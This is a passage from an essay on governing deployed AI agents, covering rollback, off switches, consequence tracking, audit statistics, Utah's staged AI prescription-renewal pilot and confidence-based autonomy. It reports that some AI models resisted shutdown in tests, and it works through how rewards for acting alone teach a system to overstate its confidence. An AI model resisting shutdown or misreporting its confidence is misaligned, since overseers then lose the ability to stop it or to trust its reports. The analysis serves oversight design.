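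*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into those that people can fully offset, partly offset or not offset at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. It also notes that undoing one agent's work may disrupt another's. If one agent recalls a refund after a second agent has closed the customer's complaint because of that refund, the customer loses the money and her complaint remains closed.

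Few agents can do much of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still. Rollback is rare partly because most systems do not record which decisions and actions followed from a given piece of information. If the refund desk learned that one carrier's tracking data had been false all week, it could not find the affected refunds without such a record.

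Compensation also doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. The shop can pay the nurse her $80 a month late, but she has still gone a month without it and may have already bought her next kettle elsewhere.

### Whether the system will accept being stopped

All these interventions assume that the system does not work against them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Acting immediately is equivalent to disabling the switch. The machine's incentive to wait is

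gain from waiting = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the action's value to the person, π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows it, and E means the average over what the machine believes. In words, the machine compares leaving the decision to the person with the best it could do alone.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to gain the shop $100 or lose it $60. Acting immediately is worth $20 on average. A manager who always judges correctly would allow the plan only if it would make money, so waiting for her decision is worth $50 on average. Waiting is still better than acting immediately if she judges correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

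Now suppose the machine is 95% sure that the plan is good. Acting immediately is worth $92, and waiting is better only if the manager is right more than about 97% of the time. If the machine is completely certain, any chance of a mistake by the manager makes waiting worse. Such a machine therefore accepts being stopped if it is unsure enough about what the person wants and the person is good enough at deciding.

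Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, while one that is too unsure will be of little use. They also argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should ignore the off switch if the toddler presses it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. If the person sometimes judges badly, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

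The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of new information. If it had other sources, the machine might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person. Training does not guarantee this, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

A stop should therefore not depend on the system's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override controls that range from slowing the agent down to ending it, built outside the agent's reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them. The refund desk's payment gate already works this way. The shop should still test the stop regularly by withdrawing the software's authority during a quiet hour and checking that no money moves.

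## Tracking consequences after the action

People will only stop a system if they know it is doing harm, and the refund desk's action log would not show most of the harm the desk does. The log records a wrong refusal just as it records a correct one, with a time, an order number and the word "refused". Evidence of whether the customer had a valid claim, complained or ever shopped there again only appears later, if at all, and usually in a different system.

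*Consequence tracking* means linking each action to its later effects, including delayed and combined ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests testing whether someone can follow a single action through authorisation, execution, evidence, intervention and remedy without losing it among technical logs and support queues. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) presents a reference model for governing companies' AI but reports no experiment. It lists scattered records as a common failure because managers then can't work out what caused an incident.

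### A record of one wrong refusal

For each action, the shop should record the proposal, the evidence, the authority used, the action itself, the immediate result, the later outcome and any correction. The table shows a complete record for a customer who bought a kettle on 3 April. The shop accepts claims for 30 days after purchase, but the software misreads the date.

| Part of the record | Entry |
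|---|---|
| Proposal | 27 April: the software proposes to refuse an $80 claim as too late |
| Evidence | The order system gives the purchase date as "03/04"; the software reads this as 4 March, 54 days before the claim |
| Authority used | The refunds manager's signed rule that the software may refuse claims made after 30 days |
| Action | 27 April: the gate permits the refusal and the software sends it |
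| Immediate result | The mail system confirms delivery; no money moves |
| Later outcome | 12 May: the customer complains and attaches a receipt dated 3 April; 18 May: a clerk overturns the refusal |
| Correction | 18 May: the shop pays her $80 and an engineer fixes the date format; 20 May: the shop pays nine other customers whose dates the software misread |

The evidence entry is especially useful because it keeps both the original text and how the software interpreted it. If the record had contained only "purchased 4 March", the clerk could still have paid this customer, but the shop would have struggled to find the other nine.

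The record has to stay open for months, and the complaints and payment systems must use the same claim number. This puts a lot of personal data in one place. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, lists privacy among the barriers to monitoring that practitioners raised at workshops.

Outcomes can't replace the ordinary log either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that results alone don't show how an agent reached them, so a reviewer who sees only that the software correctly refused a fraudster could miss that it relied on filing times.

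The shop also needs totals to put individual records in context. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends counting the tasks a system attempted, declined, escalated, corrected, reversed or abandoned, and recording how severe the failures were and how much human work was required.

### Effects that arrive late

Suppose an update doubles the software's error rate from 4% to 8%, and customers have 60 days to dispute a decision with their bank. The software then makes 40 extra errors a day, or about 2,400 by the time the shop has complete outcomes for the first day after the update. Solozobov (2026) calls this wait for outcomes the "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation of an alarm based on true outcomes. When outcomes arrived instantly, the alarm went off soon after a model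 began to deteriorate. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it never went off within the simulated period.

The usual remedy is to watch for earlier signals, such as a change in the share of claims the software pays or in the number of customers who write in twice. Solozobov tested such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes and simulating blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected how incoming transactions looked. They missed changes in the pattern of fraud that left the transactions looking the same, which no method that looks only at incoming data can detect. Fraudsters who copy honest refund claims closely enough would cause this kind of change.

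A shop can also use substitute outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports so hospitals can check an imaging AI against them. The refund desk could similarly have a model search customers' emails for signs of a wrong refusal. That model would also make mistakes, so someone would have to check a sample of its findings by hand.

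### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose half of the software's 40 daily errors are wrong refusals, and one in ten wrongly refused customers complains. The shop then receives two justified complaints a day and learns of only a tenth of the wrong refusals. It could multiply the complaints by ten to estimate the total, but only if it knew what share of these customers complain, and that share can change. If a redesigned website made the complaint form harder to find, so that only one in twenty complained, complaints would halve while the harm stayed the same.

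American health insurance shows how little complaints may reveal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that mostly cover older people, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part, or about 9% of all refusals. The other 88.5% were never appealed, so nobody tested them. If every refusal had been appealed, the insurers could have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98%.

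The true figure is probably well below 98%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, so a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. The data do not separate decisions made with AI from others.

Percentages can mislead if the counts behind them are missing. American rules now require many insurers to publish the share of appealed refusals that they overturn. This share averaged between 43% and 67% in the three markets covered by KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). But insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so 0% could mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or that it received none.

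The remedy is to look for errors among people who did not complain. The shop could contact a random sample of refused customers, but many would not reply. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected most people to ignore automated surveys and only unhappy ones to answer. Reopening a random sample of refusals avoids this problem because the customers don't have to do anything. However, a clerk can find only the errors that show in the file, and there is little to check if a customer gave up before sending her photograph.

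### Harm that appears only in total

Rao and colleagues also raise the problem of harm spread across thousands of people, which may be impossible to observe in any single case. Suppose customers file 100 claims a night, and the software refuses 36 of them but would refuse only 30 if it ignored the time of filing. Each refusal might look reasonable to a clerk, who could detect the problem only by comparing the 36% refusal rate at night with the 30% rate for the 900 daytime claims.

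About a week of records is enough to detect a gap this large. The comparison takes little work because it uses decisions the shop has already recorded and needs no audits. But it does not prove that the software is at fault, since fraud may be more common at night. To find out, the shop would have to audit claims from both groups.

Someone also has to think of comparing night with day. If the shop tries 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the software treats everyone alike. Other comparisons need information the shop does not have and may have no good reason to collect, such as customers' ethnicity.

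### Actions that change the evidence

The software's decisions also influence which customers and outcomes the shop sees later. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) analyse such feedback using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They study recommendations of content such as films and posts, so their work is an analogy for the refund desk rather than direct evidence about it.

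In one of their examples, a platform has 1,000 users, with 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Users in Group 1 have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and those in Group 2 have a 50% chance. Anyone who receives none leaves, and a new user takes their place. The newcomer is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. If *p* is Group 1's current share, its average share after one round is

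next share = *p* × (0.9 + 0.1*p*)

Group 1 therefore shrinks from 49.5% of users to 47% after one round and about 26% after ten. The share of all users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% to 47%, although the platform treats neither group any better. The refund desk's figures could improve in the same way if night workers whose claims were wrongly refused stopped shopping there, because the software would then handle fewer of the claims it gets wrong.

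Decisions also determine which outcomes anyone sees, which is the selective labels problem again. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who jails a defendant before trial and never learns whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released. It also cites evidence that testing credit software only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy across all applicants. Retraining on such data can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model that learns only from the cases it accepted moves to its most extreme permitted setting, because none of those cases contradicts it.

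More data of the same kind may not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to refunds. Suppose the shop knows the truth about only a quarter of its claims, and half of those are honest. One program treats every claim as honest and another treats every claim as fraudulent, so each is wrong about half of the known claims. If all the unknown claims are honest, the first program is wrong on 12.5% of all claims and the second on 87.5%. If they are all fraudulent, the figures are reversed. The shop's records would be identical in both cases.

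Randomness is a partial remedy. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how a platform can weaken the feedback by sometimes showing random content, though this reduces engagement in their model. The refund desk could send randomly chosen refusals to a clerk, who would investigate without seeing the software's decision and ask for the kettle back if necessary. The sample must include every kind of case the shop wants to judge, because a shop that audits only payments learns nothing about its refusals. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) formalizes this condition, treating an estimate as valid only where each case had some chance of an audit.

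Deliberately choosing some of the cases to check can reduce uncertainty about severe losses. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much the loss depends on it, relative to the cost of finding out. In tests on loans whose repayment was known but concealed, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. Someone must assume how much the hidden cases could differ from the known ones, and a wrong assumption would make the results look more certain than they are. The refund desk could use random audits to estimate its error rate and add targeted ones for large claims.

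Investigation can't always show what would have happened under a different decision. A lender learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by lending the money, and the shop would have to pay some refused customers to learn whether they would have stayed loyal. Paying a random 1% of its 300 daily refusals would cost about $240 a day. Random exceptions could be indefensible for bail or medical treatment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* adds that a medical system's recommendation may itself change the outcome. If software warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm.

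### What 50 audits a day can detect

Suppose the shop audits 50 random claims a day and knows that the software's normal error rate, *p*₀, is 4%. The number of audits it needs to detect a rise to *p*₁ is approximately

audits needed = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. By this formula, detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 234 audits, or five days, during which the software makes about 200 extra errors. Detecting a rise to 5% would take about 3,200 audits, or more than two months. If the auditors notice only half of the errors, they see the rise to 8% as a rise from 2% to 4%, and detecting it takes about 480 audits, or ten days.

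The manager could treat 17 or more errors in 250 audits as a warning. If nothing had changed, she would expect ten errors, and a false warning would occur about twice a year. False warnings become more common if she checks the running total every day and reacts as soon as it looks bad. Solozobov points to statistical methods that remain valid under continuous checking, though these usually need more audits to detect the same change.

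Random audits are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. The misplaced decimal point that turns $80 into $8,000 in one of every 10,000 claims would occur about every ten days. Because the audits cover only 5% of claims, the first such error would appear in the sample after 200 days on average, when about 20 had occurred. Without the $200 ceiling, the shop would by then have overpaid about $158,000. Investigating every payment the ceiling blocks would provide better evidence than the audits.

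### A deployed system that reports outcomes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its crash record as well as its mileage. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. In September, Waymo extended the data to over 270 million miles and again reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

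Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure in the comparison to include them. The conclusion does not depend on this correction, because without it the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Measuring rare harm takes a large amount of activity. Even over the 220.6 million miles to March, Waymo's cars had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while the human benchmark implied about 50.

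Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with a federal regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo also acknowledges that it lacks the data to adjust fully for the time of day. The figures are still good evidence that a company can track the outcomes of a system that acts on its own.

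Other companies may find it harder to track consequences as Waymo does. A serious crash is hard to miss, and American rules require Waymo to report it, but when an AI system wrongly refuses a customer's request, only the customer may notice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on the market, so regulators may miss what agents do afterwards. Companies that use these systems will therefore bear much of the responsibility for noticing harm and acting on it.

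### Making findings change something

In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. They wanted thresholds that trigger a review or correction. Similarly, Sure expects managers to use the evidence to decide whether to expand, constrain, repair or retire a system. At the refund desk, each kind of finding could have a threshold, an owner, a deadline and a consequence for what the software is allowed to do.

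| Finding | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Narrower authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in random audits | 17 or more in 250 | Refunds manager | One day | The payment ceiling falls from $200 to $50 |
| Overturned refusals with the same cause | Three in a week | Shift leader | Same day | Clerks decide refusals under that rule |
| Unequal refusal rates | A gap that audits of both groups confirm | Refunds manager | One week | Clerks decide all refusals |
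| Attempted payment far above the ceiling | One | Shift leader | Immediately | The software pauses |
| Missing audits | Fewer than 200 in five days | Refunds manager | One day | The payment ceiling falls to $50 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the deadlines should reflect the cost of waiting. If the error rate has doubled to 8%, each day's delay means 40 more errors, worth up to $3,200. If the owner has not decided by the deadline, the payment gate should apply the narrower limit automatically, so that faulty software does not keep its full authority while a manager is on holiday. The missing-audits rule is there because the shop won't find errors if it stops looking for them.

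As with approvals, the people who check should not gain from a good result. If the shop judged its shift leader by how few refusals the clerks overturned, she could improve her score by rejecting complaints. Someone who doesn't gain from a low error count should draw the audit sample and count the errors.

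## Raising and lowering autonomy by stages

A bad audit is a reason to narrow a system's authority, and a long run of good audits is a reason to widen it. Widening is riskier, because the system produced its good results under closer supervision than it will have afterwards. In January 2026 the US state of Utah launched a plan to widen a medical system's authority in stages and has published most of the documents.

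### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

The company Doctronic has a chatbot that answers health questions and can refer people to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also allows the chatbot to renew prescriptions, which American law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

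The state's licensing division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal within the agreed terms. It also promises not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. A prescription may therefore carry the name of someone who never considered it, so the name does not show who is accountable for the decision. Patients keep their right to sue the company, and either the company or the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

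The software may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

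A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or refers it to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician.

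The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What the review can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Stop a wrong renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Correct a renewal, perhaps after the patient has started taking the drug |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Find patterns, though a 30-day supply may already be used up |

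Under the agreement, the 250 reviews cover the first 250 patients across all drugs. This is a much weaker requirement than 250 reviews for each class of drug, which some accounts describe.

Accounts of phase two differ too. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so both accounts could be correct at different times. But if each of the 1,000 patients renewed one prescription, a 10% sample would leave about 900 decisions unreviewed, and the physicians' reviews were supposed to show whether phase three was safe.

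### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. News reports put the physicians' agreement with the software at either 91% or 97%. Both figures are correct but measure different things.

For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewal in 720 and escalated 280 to a physician. The first physician to review the 720 agreed with about 655 (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and considered about 43 appropriate to renew. The 97% is the share of the 720 that either physician accepted.

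The 97% comes from a procedure in which a second physician re-examined the cases the first had doubts about, but apparently not those in which the first had agreed. If each renewal had needed both physicians' approval, the figure would have been at most 91%. That lower figure is the better one for deciding whether to remove the first physician, though some of that physician's doubts may have been excessive.

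The software also seems to have been cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered about 87 of the 280 escalations (31%) unnecessary. The state welcomed this caution and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient failed to mention a new kidney disease and the software missed it, the reviewer would see no problem in the file. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, presents it as good news that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This agreement is a reasonable test of whether the software reads a file as physicians do, but two physicians with the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

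According to the AI office's memo, Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The office accepts that these matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It considered requiring access to patients' medical records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage access or offer a free video appointment, and record why patients decline. A requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of adults in Utah and may have the most to gain from the service.

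The office also noted that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with little information. This is a fair comparison, although the office concedes in its memo that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person. Its other argument, that it need not insist on medical records because physicians review every renewal, is weaker. That safeguard applies only in phase one, and patients in phase three may have neither the review nor a check of their records.

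### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the drug still works, the dose is right and new risks have appeared. Without these checks, patients who keep renewing may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

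The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board's role is advisory.

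The reply addresses the board's worry about phase one but not its worry about what follows. While a physician approves every output, the system is still advising, and the board objected mainly to the later point when it would begin to act. The board's complaint about consultation was also fair. As late as July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) described the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

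The objections had some effect. In May the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and adding safeguards for several other drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and the patient would need up-to-date laboratory results on file. This seems inconsistent with the claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete from its terms of service a statement that it could not be held liable for malpractice. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed, the terms have been updated and an independent evaluation has begun. Officials later set up a joint working group with the board.

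Doctors outside the state government remained uneasy. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it allows one extension of up to 12 months. It is unclear whether the state granted the extension or whether Doctronic's system has since moved to phase two. Utah added other pilots that month, for prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. The state announced outside evaluators at the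 same time, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

Letting an AI system write a first prescription is a larger step than letting it renew one, because no clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient. Good results with renewals would be weak evidence of how well the system would handle first prescriptions.

### What 250 patients can and can't establish

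If physicians found no errors in 250 independent decisions, the true error rate would probably be below 1.2%. That would be useful evidence about the average renewal, but the average covers drugs with very different risks. Even if each of the 250 requests were equally likely to be for any of 190 drugs, about 50 drugs would not come up. Real requests cluster on a few popular drugs, so even more drugs would be missing.

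Suppose 2% of requests are for apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding. Phase one would then include about five patients taking it, and even if the software handled all five renewals correctly, its error rate for the drug could still be as high as 45%. The software could enter phase two with good evidence on blood pressure tablets and almost none on apixaban. Utah could have avoided this by letting each group of drugs move to the next phase separately.

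The agreement names three benchmarks for phase one: how many requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of them. The state's April letter says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two but gives no figure. Unless one is set beforehand, officials could read a result of 91% as either a pass or a failure.

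None of these benchmarks measures what happened to the patients. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that physicians' disagreements with the software involved at most minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may never connect it to the renewal. The page also says there was not yet robust evidence of benefit, although the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) had promised to track whether patients took their medicine more reliably.

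Evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Medical Economics (2026) reports that officials decided to proceed partly because of a company comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time. Those patients had new complaints, whereas the decision to renew a prescription depends on what has changed since the last one.

Utah had good grounds for running phase one because it gave the software a narrow task with a written list of drugs, kept the power to stop it, and published enough for outsiders to find the weaknesses. But the published results are a weak basis for ending that phase, since they come from the company's own reviewers, rely on files the software compiled, and don't separate the risky drugs from the rest.

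### Rules for promotion and demotion

The refund desk can illustrate a stricter procedure. Suppose the shop wants its software to pay claims under $50 without review. A $2 review that catches half of the errors is worth its cost on these claims only if more than 8% of payments are wrong. The shop sets its limit at 5%, below that threshold, to allow for mistakes in its estimates.

1. *Write down the test first.* The shop fixes the class of action, the number of cases, the pass mark and the date.

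2. *Run a limited trial.* For 30 days, the software may pay up to 100 small claims a day by itself. The shop picks them at random from those that qualify, so nobody can fill the trial with easy ones. At most $5,000 a day is at risk.

3. *Audit without showing the software's answer.* Clerks judge a random 1,500 of the 3,000 payments, at a cost of about $3,000. The software passes if they find 60 errors or fewer. If its true error rate is 3%, it will almost certainly pass. At 4% it has about an even chance, and at 5% only about a 4% chance.

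4. *Keep the builders away from the decision.* The engineers who built the software should not choose the cases, score them or sign the promotion. Utah only half achieved this, since the state decides on promotion but the company's physicians did the scoring.

5. *Widen in steps.* A trial of 100 claims a day may be too small to attract organised fraud. The shop should therefore go to 300 a day before it includes every small claim, and keep auditing at each step.

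6. *Demote automatically.* If 17 of the latest 250 audits show errors, the payment gate goes back to requiring a clerk's approval, without waiting for a meeting. To return, the software has to pass a new trial. The demotion mark (6.8%) is well above the promotion mark (4%), so ordinary chance won't move the software up and down every week.

Demoting the software also requires enough clerks to handle the claims. If the shop has kept only two of its five clerks, they can handle 400 claims a day, and 600 customers a day will wait. The shop might then be tempted to leave faulty software running. Utah's agreement has no automatic demotion, whatever the error rate, but the state can demand a plan, change the terms or cancel.

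Even a strict test lets some bad software through, and how much depends on what the engineers submit. Let *b* be the share of submitted versions that are bad, *q* the chance that a bad one passes, and *g* the chance that a good one passes. Then

share of promotions that are harmful = *bq* ÷ (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*g*)

Suppose bad versions have a 5% error rate and good ones 3%, so that a bad version has about a 4% chance of passing the test (*q*) and a good one about 99% (*g*). If half of the submitted versions are bad, about 4% of promotions are harmful. If nine in ten are bad, about 27% of promotions are harmful, even though the test is the same. An engineering team that submits ten bad versions in a row has about a one in three chance of getting at least one promoted. The shop should therefore count every attempt and require more evidence from a team that has failed several times.

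### When earned autonomy runs out

A decision to give an AI system more autonomy rests on evidence about one version of the software, one set of cases and one operating environment. Any of these can change without anyone deciding to give the system more autonomy.

Changing the software is the clearest case where earlier results may no longer apply. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it too cautious. This may well help patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured on the untuned version. If the tuned version approves some of the 280 requests in 1,000 that the old one escalated, it will be deciding harder cases, and the earlier approvals are not evidence that it can decide those correctly. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs later, which would need their own trial.

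The legal scholar Michelle Mello calls a related danger "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to make significant changes without the scrutiny the first version received. Requiring every new version to start again in phase one would prevent this but might discourage companies from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of old cases after every change, and to require a new trial if the software decides any class of case differently.

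Gradual change calls for an expiry date. The shop can estimate how long a promotion should last by assuming that errors grow at a steady rate:

months of autonomy = (limit − upper bound on the current error rate) ÷ monthly rise in the error rate

A more precise estimate of the error rate justifies a longer period of autonomy. Suppose the audits find 45 errors in 1,500 payments, or 3%, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.7%. If the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month as products and fraudsters change, it could reach the 5% limit in a little over six months. If the same 3% came from only 250 audits, the upper bound would be about 4.8%, and the promotion should last about one month.

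The monthly rise is the hardest number to get, because detecting such small changes takes thousands of audits. The shop may have to assume a pessimistic figure and shorten the period accordingly. The formula also doesn't account for sudden changes. If a new supplier's kettles start failing in April, a promotion that expires in June is already out of date. Events such as a new supplier, a change in the returns policy or a jump in the number of claims should therefore end a promotion early.

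For medicines, the surroundings include the patient, who may have become pregnant or developed kidney disease since the last renewal. Utah's agreement therefore limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. The May memo proposed specific intervals for the riskier drugs. People taking apixaban, for example, would see a physician at about 90 days and every six months after that.

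### When the system's own confidence sets its freedom

Promotion to a higher stage determines what the software may do in general. Many systems also decide case by case, letting the software act alone when its confidence is high and having it ask a person when its confidence is low. This works only if the reported confidence is accurate, and rewarding the software for acting alone can lead it to overstate its confidence.

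A common way to train for honest confidence is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the software's true chance of being right is *p* and it reports *r*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when *r* equals *p*, and honesty is the best policy.

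Suppose the software may pay a claim alone only if it reports at least 95%, and its training also rewards it for finishing claims without help. On a claim where its true chance of being right is 90%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for an honest report and 0.0925 for a report of 95%. Any reward for acting alone that exceeds the difference of 0.0025 will teach the software to exaggerate. The incentive is strongest just below the threshold, where a small exaggeration adds very little penalty and lets the software act alone.

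One way out is to stop rewarding the software for acting alone, but the shop wants it to finish more claims, since that is where the savings are. Another is to make the reward depend on whether the action was right. Suppose the software gains 1 point for a correct payment, loses 19 for a wrong one and gets nothing for passing the claim to a clerk. Acting alone is then worth

*p* − 19(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 19

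which is positive only if *p* is above 95%. The software now does best by acting in exactly the cases in which the shop wants it to act.

This solution requires someone to find the errors. If the shop discovers only half of the wrong payments and counts the rest as correct, the system scores better on average by acting alone whenever *p* is above 90%. Raising the penalty to 39 points would restore the 95% threshold, but to choose that figure the shop would have to know that it misses half of the errors, which it could learn only from regular blind audits.

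The shop should also check the reports directly. About 96% of the claims that the software rates between 95% and 97% should turn out to be right. If only 90% are right, the shop should stop using the reports to grant freedom until engineers have corrected them.

The software's confidence, like an agent's own grading of risk, is safer as a reason to add checks than to remove them, and some referrals should be compulsory however confident it is. In another of Utah's renewal pilots, run by Legion Health, the software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The software can miss any of the first four. The patient's request is the easiest to enforce, because a button can send it straight to a clinician without involving the model.

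## How control is lost as autonomy grows

AI systems often gain autonomy without a decision like the one Utah's officials must make before Doctronic's software moves to its next phase. Someone switches off a prompt that keeps interrupting, or a manager gives one supervisor a few more systems to watch, and nobody repeats the tests that justified the original arrangement. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, calls this "gradual authority migration". Staff start to treat the software's advice as the standard, managers redesign the work around it, and people remain formally responsible for decisions that the software effectively makes. Howarth's argument is conceptual, so the evidence has to come from studies and incidents, and some of it is limited.

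### Permissions that widen for convenience

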